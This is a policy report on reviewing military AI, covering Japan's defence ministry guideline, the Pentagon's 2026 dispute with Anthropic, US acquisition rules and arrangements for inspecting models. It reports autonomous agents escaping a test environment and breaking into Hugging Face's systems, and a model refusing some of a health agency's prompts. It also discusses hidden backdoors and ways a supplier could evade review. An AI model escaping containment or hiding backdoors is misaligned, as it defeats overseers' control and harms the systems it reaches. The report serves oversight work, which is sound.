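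Requirement A-2 rules out lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". Reviewers check whether the concept allows an appropriate level of human judgment and keeps the weapon within a responsible chain of command. An armed vessel passes easily if an officer approves every launch. It is harder to judge a mode in which the officer sends the vessel into an area and it attacks any warship it recognises there.

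It is unclear whether A-2 would forbid the second mode. According to *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介* (有本, 2025), a lawyer's survey of international debates on military AI, Japan has described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further operator intervention. The second mode fits that description. But A-2 is about weapons that lack appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command, and a commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target could argue that she had supplied both.

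The second reading fits the guideline's wording better. The ministry wrote that weapons with some autonomy can reduce human error and save labour as long as people stay involved, and it did not require a person to approve each attack. This leaves much the same uncertainty as the word "appropriate" does in the American directive. The ministry also describes A-2 as its current policy, which it may revise as international talks continue, whereas A-1 reflects legal duties that it cannot change by revising the guideline.

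### Seventeen questions for the technical review

A finished vessel may lack the human control described in its concept. The technical review is meant to check whether the prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting A-1 and A-2 in service, and whether the project has reduced its risks. The reviewers work through 17 questions under seven headings.

| Requirement | What the reviewers ask | What this could mean for the vessel |
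|---|---|---|
| B-1: human responsibility | Can the operator intervene and control the AI at the right time and to the right degree? Are the AI's role, the operator's role and the operator's responsibility clear? | The officer has time to refuse a launch and knows which checks are hers |
| B-2: operator understanding | Can operators learn how the AI behaves and how well it performs? Does the design discourage over-reliance? Is there a way to correct faults that operators notice? | Officers know how the recogniser performs in fog |
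| B-3: fairness | Has the project set fairness requirements for its data? Is bias in the model within an acceptable level, and can the project correct it? | The training images include local fishing boats |
| B-4: verifiability and transparency | Are the processes, methods, data and algorithms clear, and can someone verify them later? Who is accountable? | Records identify the images and settings behind each version |
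| B-5: reliability and validity | Do tests use several measures and realistic data? Does connected equipment stay reliable? Is the AI easy to maintain, and has the project considered security? | A slow recogniser does not delay the steering |
| B-6: safety | Does the design include a mechanism that reduces the risk of malfunction or serious accident? | The launcher locks when the recogniser's input is faulty |
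| B-7: law | Has the project considered measures to prevent breaches of law and internal rules? | The vessel cannot launch outside the area in its orders |

None of these questions has a numerical pass mark. Three ask only whether the project has considered something, so a project office could answer yes after considering a measure and rejecting it. Depending on how strict it is, a panel could ask for the reasons and test results or accept a paragraph of explanation.

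Bias is one example of how the questions need adapting to weapons. For B-3, the ministry suggests several programs from the American toolkit. Some check whether a model discriminates by race, gender or age, which is of little use for a model that recognises ships. Another compares a model's performance on different parts of its data, which would help more because the panel could look at errors on fishing boats, ferries and warships separately.

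#### Operator control

Under B-1, the panel has to decide when and how much the officer must be able to intervene. If the picture from the vessel reaches her 20 seconds late, a ferry travelling at 20 knots will have moved about 200 metres. Even with a working approval step, she may then approve an attack on a target that looks clear but now has the ferry in front of it. The panel would need to know the delay in normal conditions and under jamming, and then decide whether the vessel should show her the age of the picture or reject approvals based on an old one.

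The question about the operator's responsibility could do harm if reviewers treat it as paperwork. A manual can make an officer responsible for checking every target even though her screen shows only a coloured box. She would then be blamed for mistakes she could not have caught. The panel should therefore check that she has the information and time for each duty the manual gives her.

B-1 also concentrates on operators. A-2 covers commanders as part of the chain of command, but they too can lose control if they do not understand what they are ordering. If a commander sends out twelve vessels and assigns two officers to supervise them, the panel can learn little from the design of one officer's screen about whether the two can supervise all twelve.

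#### Over-reliance and correction

B-2 requires measures against over-reliance but does not specify them. The project could hide the recogniser's answer until the officer has given her own, or occasionally insert a false mark in training. Hiding the answer takes time, so it may work better on a slow patrol than during an attack by fast boats. The ministry points to the TOAST questionnaire as a way to show that officers understand the system, but it records only what the officers themselves report.

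The last question under B-2 covers what happens after an operator notices a fault. The ministry includes it because people will discover new malfunctions using the AI in real conditions. For the vessel, a good mechanism might let the officer flag a fishing boat that the recogniser marked as a warship, save the picture and the software version, and switch off automatic marking for that type of boat. Engineers could then retrain the model and test it before sending it back.

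Letting officers retrain the recogniser at sea would be dangerous, because each vessel might soon carry a different, untested model. But if only the contractor can correct the model, the armed forces depend on the contractor's speed and willingness. The panel should therefore ask who will correct the model and whether the contract obliges them to do so.

#### Malfunction

The only question in B-6 is whether the design includes a safety mechanism that reduces the risk of malfunction or a serious accident. Almost any warning light reduces risk a little, so the answer means little until the panel knows which malfunctions the mechanism covers and how often it works. The ministry's example is a program that detects unusual data. Such a program could warn that the vessel's camera is sending abnormal images, but engineers would still have to decide whether the vessel should stop, return or lock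 its missiles.

The question doesn't cover switching the system off. The Political Declaration, which Japan has endorsed and the guideline reproduces, gives disengaging or deactivating a system as an example of how to respond to unintended behaviour. Since the ministry presents the guideline as a way to carry out such commitments, the panel has good grounds to require a tested shutdown for the vessel. The guideline would be better if it included this requirement explicitly, because a future panel might not impose it.

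### Four milestones

The ministry lists four points for the technical review, introduced by "such as", so it can add others. For the vessel, the panel's work would change from one to the next:

1. **Before the project starts**, there is no design to inspect. The panel can check that the plan gives the officer a clear role and that the contractor will keep the records B-4 requires.
2. **Before design approval**, the panel can trace how an approval or cancellation travels from the officer's screen to the launcher. Changes are still fairly cheap.
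3. **Before testing**, the panel can check the test plan, for instance whether it includes crowded fishing grounds, jamming and officers who have not helped to design the vessel.
4. **Before operations begin**, the panel can compare the test results with what the project office promised.

Only the last of the named milestones comes after the trials. By then the ministry may have spent several years on the vessel, and the navy may be waiting for it. If the panel finds at that point that officers approve too many wrong targets, it will be under pressure to accept a warning in the manual instead of a new screen.

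Earlier use by ordinary crews would reduce this problem. The guideline recommends, but does not require, involving future users from the concept stage and lending prototypes to units so they can try them and report faults to the developers. Once the units can manage the remaining risks, the development side hands that job over to them. Early trials work only if a project has time to act on the crews' complaints.

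#### What happens when a project fails

The ministry cancels a project that fails the legal and policy review, but the guideline does not prescribe cancellation for one that fails the technical review. Its appendix treats the technical questions as a framework for discussion. The project office answers them, considers how to deal with the risks that emerge, and continues the work. A poor answer about the vessel's shutdown would therefore probably lead to a redesign.

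That is reasonable during development, when most prototypes have faults, but less so just before operations begin, when somebody needs the authority to say no. The ministry planned to set out the reviews' detailed procedures and organisation separately, and these may give the panel that authority. It does not appear to have published them, so companies and the public cannot tell whether the panel can stop a project or only advise on it.

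#### Projects that had already begun

The ministry decides case by case how to treat projects that were under way when it published the guideline, considering the guideline's intent and each project's progress. This exception covers much of its current work. Of the four AI projects the summary lists as examples, only the ground-robot project, scheduled for fiscal years 2025 to 2027, could have started after the guideline. Research on a long-endurance underwater vehicle was due to end in fiscal year 2024, before the guideline came out. Work on AI for unmanned aircraft began in fiscal year 2022, and work on the combat-support vessel began in fiscal year 2024.

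The real vessel may therefore not go through all the steps described above. Officials can still apply the later milestones to it, because the project runs until fiscal year 2030. But if the contract did not require training records from the start, a review in 2028 may be too late to recover them.

### The independence of the reviewers

In both reviews, people from the ministry examine its own project office. The legal and policy panel includes legal experts and the responsible offices, and is part of a body that makes overall decisions about AI equipment. The technical panel consists of internal staff with specialist knowledge of AI. It seeks opinions from outside experts "as necessary", because some questions may require advanced knowledge of safety or quality control. The guideline does not give those experts a vote or the right to see a project's files.

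The Japan Times described the objectivity and reliability of the screening as a key challenge because ministry officials are responsible for it. The concern is fair because the same ministry wants the vessel, pays for it and has promised to promote AI in defence equipment. A panel member might work in the same agency as the project's manager or expect to run a similar project next year, and the guideline has no rule on such conflicts of interest.

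Nakatani's announcement did not address this concern. The main protection in the ministry's arrangement is that the panel is separate from the project office and can ask outsiders for advice. Internal reviewers do have practical advantages, since they can see secret test results without lengthy clearance procedures, follow the vessel through all four milestones and recognise problems they have met in other projects. An outside professor who attends one meeting might see little more than the project office's slides.

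The need for expertise is a stronger reason to involve outsiders regularly. Japan's Ministry of Defense acknowledged in its 2024 policy that its personnel could not realistically handle all AI-related work alone. It had bought outside advice on AI since fiscal year 2020 and recruited private-sector specialists since fiscal year 2021, so "internal" reviewers may include people with industry experience. But Hinata-Yamaguchi describes the ministry's AI offices as small and its recruitment as difficult, in a country short of software engineers. The few people who understand a ship-recognition system well enough to review it may also be needed to develop it.

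The phrase "as necessary" leaves too much discretion to a panel that may not recognise the gaps in its own knowledge. A firmer rule would require the panel to consult an outside specialist on every high-risk system and to record why it rejected any advice. The government could look for specialists at the AI Safety Institute, which it set up in February 2024 to study ways of evaluating AI. In its policy, the ministry promised to cooperate with the institute as needed.

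### What B-4 obliges a company to disclose

Even an independent, expert panel can learn very little if the contractor withholds its design information. Requirement B-4 addresses this directly. Reviewers ask whether the project has made clear the processes, methods, data and algorithms behind the AI, and whether someone can later verify that they were sound. They also ask whether the development team, including its companies, has named a person accountable for the system.

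Contractors could satisfy this wording with very different amounts of disclosure. One might submit a two-page description of the vessel's recogniser, giving the type of network, the number of training images and the seas they came from. Another might let the panel examine the training code, weights and images. Both could claim to have made their algorithm clear, but only the second would let specialists look for a hidden trigger or discover that most of the images labelled "fishing boat" are mislabelled.

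The appendix to the ministry's guideline suggests two programs that help to explain a model's outputs, both of which need a working model to analyse. It also suggests data cards and model cards, which are standard forms for describing a dataset or a model. The cards are close to the two-page description, because they require only that the company fill them in honestly. They are still useful because they record specific claims that the panel can test.

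The voluntary business guidance that the ministry quoted in 2024 advised developers to document their data collection, labelling and algorithms so that third parties could verify them as far as possible. B-4 mentions later verification but not third parties. Leaving them out, perhaps because of military secrecy, allows an internal panel to accept documents that no outsider could use.

#### Can the ministry compel a company to answer?

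The guideline gives officials no power to compel a company. Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote it for the people who plan and carry out development projects, and the project office, rather than the contractor, answers to the panel. If the panel wants the vessel's training data, it has to ask the project office, which can hand over only what it has received from the contractor. To get more, the office needs a suitable contract term or the company's consent.

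The panel may still have some indirect power, because a company that wants the ministry to approve its design has a reason to answer questions. That reason weakens as the vessel nears completion, so the project office would do better to turn B-4 into a list of deliverables before it signs any contract. The list would specify which records the company must provide, in what form and for which versions, and who may read them.

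Even a willing contractor might be unable to give reviewers access to its recogniser's underlying model if that model belongs to a foreign company. Japan faced a similar restriction on the F-2 fighter's source code. A licence or an export rule could block access to an AI model, so the project office should ask about both before design approval.

The Japan Times warned that companies might resist disclosure, but it did not report that any had refused. Resistance is plausible given how American contractors have defended their designs, though the American experience does not show how often Japanese companies will resist. They may be more willing to disclose to a ministry that is a major customer, or less willing if they make most of their money from civilian products.

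#### Rules on secrecy

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's contract rules are much more detailed on secrecy. Its *装備品等の調達に係る秘密保全対策ガイドライン* applies to contractors that handle any of three legal categories of defence and state secrets. A contractor must check its secrecy arrangements at least monthly and submit to inspections by the ministry. The ministry can inspect again when it considers this necessary, even after the contract has ended.

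These inspections cover locks, computers, staff and records, but give officials no right to check whether a recognition system confuses ferries with warships. They show, however, that Japanese defence contractors already accept intrusive inspection on their premises when a contract requires it. The ministry could write a similar clause for AI, allowing inspectors to examine training records and test logs. Companies might object more strongly, because these inspectors would see the product itself.

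The secrecy rules could also make it harder for contractors to use outside help. A contractor must exclude secrets from any agreement to share information with third parties. Third parties are all those without a direct contract with the ministry, expressly including parent companies, consultants and auditors. If the vessel's recogniser failed in a secret trial, for example, the contractor could not simply send the pictures to the company that supplied the base model, or to an auditor it had hired.

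The panel's own experts face a smaller obstacle, because a specialist whom the ministry hires directly is not a third party under this definition. She would still need the ministry's permission to enter the place where the contractor keeps the secrets. Computers that handle the secrets may not have built-in wireless networking, and they normally stay on the secure site with no outside connection. If the vessel's model is secret and stays on the contractor's machines, the specialist will therefore have to travel to it and cannot count on running her tests on a large cloud service.

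The secrecy rules do not entitle a contractor to withhold its algorithm from the ministry. They restrict sharing secrets with others, and they do not turn a company's trade secrets into state secrets. A contractor that cites "secrecy" when the panel asks for its training code is more likely protecting its commercial interests, which the two sides have to settle through the contract's intellectual property terms.

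### Progress by 2026

The ministry called its June 2025 text version 1 and said it would update it as AI changed. In March 2026, Hinata-Yamaguchi judged Japan's progress with military AI modest. Most of the work had gone into institutions and procedures, while technical work was still at the stage of developing concepts and finding out what works. If so, few high-risk prototypes can have reached the last technical milestone by then, and it would be too early to judge the reviews by how many weapons they stopped.

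Outsiders may find it hard to judge the reviews even afterwards, because the guideline does not require the ministry to publish their results, the reviewers' names or the reasons for cancelling a project. Much of a weapon's test record has to stay secret, but the ministry could publish how many systems it reviewed, sent back for changes and cancelled each year without revealing how any of them work.

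The reviewers will also have to work faster. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the ministry called in September 2026 for the greatest possible use of AI "while maintaining human involvement". After studying Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, it concluded that Japan's forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making, Jiji Press reported. The ministry planned to include that conclusion in a revision of Japan's three main security documents by the end of the year. On the vessel, faster decisions would give the officer less time to look at each ship, so the panel would have to examine her screen and the picture delay again even if nobody had changed the recogniser.

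## American disputes with commercial AI suppliers, 2025 and 2026

Japan's reviewers examine systems that their own ministry commissioned, so the project office can ask for design information before the contractor starts work. American officials also buy access to general-purpose AI models that companies built mainly for civilian customers. By the time of the purchase, the company has made most of the choices a reviewer would ask about. In 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute with one such supplier, Anthropic, over what the armed forces may do with its Claude models.

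### What the Pentagon gets with a commercial model

A company that sells access to a commercial model normally keeps the weights, decides when to replace the model and sets the terms of use. Its customers may see only an interface, through which they send requests and receive answers. An official can run black-box tests through that interface, but if the supplier later changes the model, the results are for a version the armed forces no longer use.

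The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a military version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before it replaces the old one. This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government did not contest it. If it is right, the model a reviewer tests is the one people will use.

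Anthropic could still limit the military's use of Claude in two ways. It trains the model's behaviour, which can include refusing a request, and that behaviour comes with the model. It also had a usage policy, a list of things that customers promise not to do. The policy for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

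A model's refusals can surprise a customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. A reviewer testing a model from outside can find out whether it refuses a particular request, but cannot list every request it would refuse.

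### From contract talks to a blacklist

The Pentagon's relations with Anthropic were good at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. They began to disagree that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

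Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

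Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also told all companies that do business with the armed forces to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

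Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had just written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied one of the laws. That law concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning either. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

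The case under the second law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI purchases during a war.

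On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. It concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear further restrictions on tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised under the contract, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. It reached this result by reading the statute's words "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

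Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading is very broad, because every developer of a language model trains it to do some things and not others. This reading could give the Pentagon strong leverage over any supplier whose model refuses a military request.

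On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's August ruling remains in effect.

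### Whether the Pentagon asked to inspect Claude

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about permitted uses of Claude. According to the account of the negotiations given by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not ask to inspect Claude's code, weights or training data. Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access" to the models "for every LAWFUL purpose" was also about use rather than inspection.

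The Pentagon raised concerns about what might be hidden in the model only when it had to justify the designation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In court the government offered no evidence for the second claim and stopped relying on it. It argued instead that AI models are opaque in general, so a future version might contain a harmful change that testers would miss.

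Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model before deployment, partly with prompts that imitate its intended uses, and that the government had not shown these tests to be inadequate. The closest thing to an inspection in the case is an audit the department mentioned of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The department did not claim that it had found any.

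Lin's finding settles the legal point on the evidence before her. But as Casper and colleagues pointed out, testing a model with prompts cannot rule out a backdoor, so the government's worry about opaque models is reasonable. That worry applies equally to every other supplier whose weights officials have not examined, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

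A ban on one company does little to solve that general problem. The first law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but Lin found no such discussion in his notices. One obvious measure would have been to let government specialists examine the weights. Another would have been to keep an approved version in service and refuse later ones, which the Pentagon could already do.

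### Who should decide on human control?

The Pentagon's case starts with accountability. Trump and Hegseth argued that the president and the officials he appoints should decide how the armed forces fight, because a technology company's executives have no such authority. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. If so, a commander could have to wait for an answer during an attack.

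Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, made this point more generally. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the forces depend on.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over operations. Amodei said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. On weapons, he mainly argued to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and said the company had based its proposals on its knowledge of how these models behave and fail. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible,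 so a promise to obey existing law was not enough.

The two sides were closer on weapons than their language suggests. WFMD reported that in February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, so "all lawful uses" includes weapons that Parnell said the department did not want. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself whether to use Claude in such weapons, while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule that out.

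Whether the armed forces should ever use such weapons is a political question, and the Pentagon has a good argument that a supplier's terms of service are the wrong place to settle it. Anthropic may well know more than the Pentagon about whether Claude is reliable enough for such a weapon, which is an empirical question. A technical reviewer can ask Anthropic for the tests behind its claim and run her own on the mission in question, instead of taking either side's word.

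The contract wording alone would also have done little to ensure human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had to trust the department to respect the prohibition. Neither version of the contract would have let anyone check whether an operator had enough time to cancel an attack.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon had signed agreements of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil that December. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems. The companies have published few of their terms, so a full comparison is impossible.

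Of the suppliers, OpenAI published the most about its agreement. It announced the agreement, which covers classified work, within hours of the ban on Anthropic and released extracts the next day. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The extracts also cite the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09. A few days later, OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

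The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract locks in the current rules, so a later change in policy would not loosen the contract's limits. But the current directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so locking it in does not create that requirement.

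OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, which keeps them off the weapons, and that it would operate its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. Amodei, who heads a rival company, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. Outsiders cannot check this judgement without seeing the filters work on classified tasks.

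| Supplier | Permitted uses | Safeguards | Testing and government access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until the ban) | Most uses, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Training; a monitor that records risk scores Anthropic cannot see | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to existing law and policy | Cloud only; filters that OpenAI runs; cleared staff | Extracts cite the Pentagon's testing rules but give no right to inspect weights |
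| xAI | All lawful uses, according to Axios | Not public | Not public |

Company-run filters also create work for a reviewer. If OpenAI's model answers a question about a target but the company's filter blocks the answer, the operator sees a system failure, whichever component caused it. If the company adjusts the filter, the reviewer has to repeat some of her tests even though the model's weights are the same. She would need notice of changes to the model and the filter, and a log showing which of them blocked a request.

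### What the 2026 purchasing rules require

The Pentagon wrote its position into policy while it was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January requires the purchasing office to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. It also directs officials to use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and to make "objectivity" a main criterion for choosing models.

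These rules govern what the customer may do with a model. An "any lawful use" clause does not entitle an official to see the weights, the training records or the supplier's test results, so the official still has to negotiate for those separately. A project office with such a clause could easily assume that it also had full access to the model.

For reviewers, the memo mostly means less time and weaker rules, because of the 30-day target for new commercial models and the waivers described in the section on testing. It also makes their work more important, because if a supplier may no longer prohibit a risky use, the remaining checks are the law, the Pentagon's own directives and the people who apply them.

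The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is more helpful. It bars suppliers from making unapproved changes, and an official could turn that rule into a contract term that requires notice of every new version, a description of the changes and time to test before the switch. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to create a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, but the framework is not due until June 2027, long after the 30-day target took effect. Senators have also proposed a bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

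### The cuts to the operational test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which should give the most independent opinion on a finished weapon, now has fewer staff. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the services would report frankly on weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves test plans for major programmes, watches the trials and reports to Congress on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

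The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had 94 staff when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its reorganisation in late May 2025. His memo limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of 51%. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

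Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging" and warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. Hegseth's argument has some force, since the services run most of the trials themselves and several offices may review the same test plan. But some of this duplication was deliberate, because Congress wanted a second opinion from people who did not answer to the service buying the weapon.

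The staff cuts make it less likely that one of the office's specialists will have time to study a contractor's training data, though the staffing figures do not show how many faults the office will now miss. AI adds to the workload because each new model may need new trials. With half the staff, the office can still meet its legal duty to report, but its reports may depend more on what the services and contractors choose to tell it.

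### A targeting AI and a flight planner

Even a well-staffed project office needs to know which evidence to demand. The Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for developing programs in short cycles with frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether those rules and related guidance cover what an office should do when the software contains AI. Both are at Purdue University, and one has worked in defence purchasing.

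Lugo and Davis invented two projects and took both through the pathway's planning phase, which comes before full development. The first is a targeting AI that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where communications are poor. The second is a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes from weather, airspace and aircraft data for a person to check. Because both projects followed the same purchasing rules, differences in how well the rules worked should come mainly from the AI.

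For each of five concerns, they looked up which documents the project team must produce and what those documents should contain under the rules. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting AI | What the team must work out for itself | The flight planner |
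|---|---|---|---|
| Data and rights | Partial | How to record the origin of training data and how accurate the labels must be | Uses established data with known owners |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the team finds the CDAO's separate AI guidance | Ordinary software tests are enough |
| Security and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data, weights, software and settings | Ordinary version control is enough |
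| Monitoring and updates | Partial | How far performance may fall before retraining or a new approval | Ordinary maintenance is enough |
| Human oversight | Partial | How to prove that an operator can supervise, override and disengage the AI | A planner checks a route against known rules |

No concern was rated "absent". The Pentagon has plenty of guidance on AI, but much of it is in documents outside the core instruction, and a busy team may not find it or may treat it as optional. Lugo and Davis give the example of a targeting error that the office cannot explain. Without a record that links the data, weights and software in each release, the office may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, poisoned data or a fault in another company's base model.

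The finding on human oversight matters most for a technical review. The Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible AI plan call for human judgment and a way to disengage a system. But the pathway requires neither an oversight plan nor a fixed check before development that the design makes oversight possible. A team could complete every mandatory planning document without showing how the operator will recognise a doubtful recommendation or stop the system. This hardly matters for the flight planner, because a person can check the route against the fuel and weather data, but the operator of the targeting AI has to judge a recommendation whose reasons she may not be able to see.

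Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with mandatory content on data, retraining, traceability and oversight. The change seems modest, since other guidance already contains most of this content. It would also help in dealing with commercial suppliers, because an office that must submit a record of weights and data versions has a reason to ask for it before signing a contract.

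Both projects in the study are imaginary, so it shows where the written rules leave gaps but not how often those gaps affect real offices. An experienced manager might fill every gap through the contract. One person assigned all the ratings, and another could reasonably have rated some of the "partial" results "explicit" or "absent". The study covers only the planning stage, not what happens when a supplier delivers a new model or an operator first uses it.

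The choice of documents also affects the result. The list dates from November 2025, before Hegseth's January strategy, and omits Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual on testing AI. The directive and the manual both contain requirements on operators that could apply to a targeting system, so the oversight gap is in the purchasing pathway and not necessarily in Pentagon policy as a whole. However, the "partial" rating for monitoring and updates may be too high, because it relies partly on a 2025 White House budget office memo about buying AI. That memo exempts AI bought as part of a national security system, which a targeting AI would almost certainly be.

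## Inspecting an algorithm without taking a copy

A reviewer can examine a contractor's recogniser without owning a copy of it. At least six arrangements fall between full handover and trusting the company's word, and a ministry can combine them. All of them need the company's consent, preferably in the contract.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer learns | What the company risks | How a company could evade it |
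|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the company's premises | How the system and its records look on that day | Staff time; a visitor who remembers a design idea | Narrow the questions; prepare a tidy demonstration |
| Secure reading room | What the code, weights and data contain, over weeks of work | A leak from a room it does not fully control | Supply old or incomplete files |
| Escrow | Nothing until release, then everything in the deposit | Release under a badly drafted condition | Deposit files that do not work; dispute the condition |
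| Cleared independent assessor | The assessor's conclusions | An assessor who later works for a rival | Pick a friendly assessor; limit the scope |
| Government-run test interface | How the model responds to the ministry's own inputs | Imitation of the model from its answers | Field a different model from the one in the test |
| Model card | What the company claims | A few hints about the design | Leave out bad results |

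On a visit, the company controls the computers and often the agenda. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A reviewer who visits the drone's maker should at least bring her own images and choose which training records to open.

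A secure reading room gives the reviewer more time. It holds the code, weights and data on computers with no outside connection. She needs to run the model there as well as read files, so the room must have enough processors. She can calculate which altered images fool the recogniser, then leave with her findings but not the files. The company still decides what goes into the room, and if it supplies last year's weights, her findings may not apply to the current model.

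Under escrow, the company deposits its files with a neutral agent, who releases them to the ministry after a set event such as bankruptcy or a fatal accident. Escrow doesn't help with a review before the weapon enters service, but it helps later, because an outside investigator typically starts with black-box access and needs the model holder's cooperation to get further, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain. The release condition should be something the agent can verify, such as 30 days without a requested fix, because the two sides could argue for years about "a serious safety concern". The agent should also run each deposited model on sample images, or the ministry might discover only after an accident that the files are useless.

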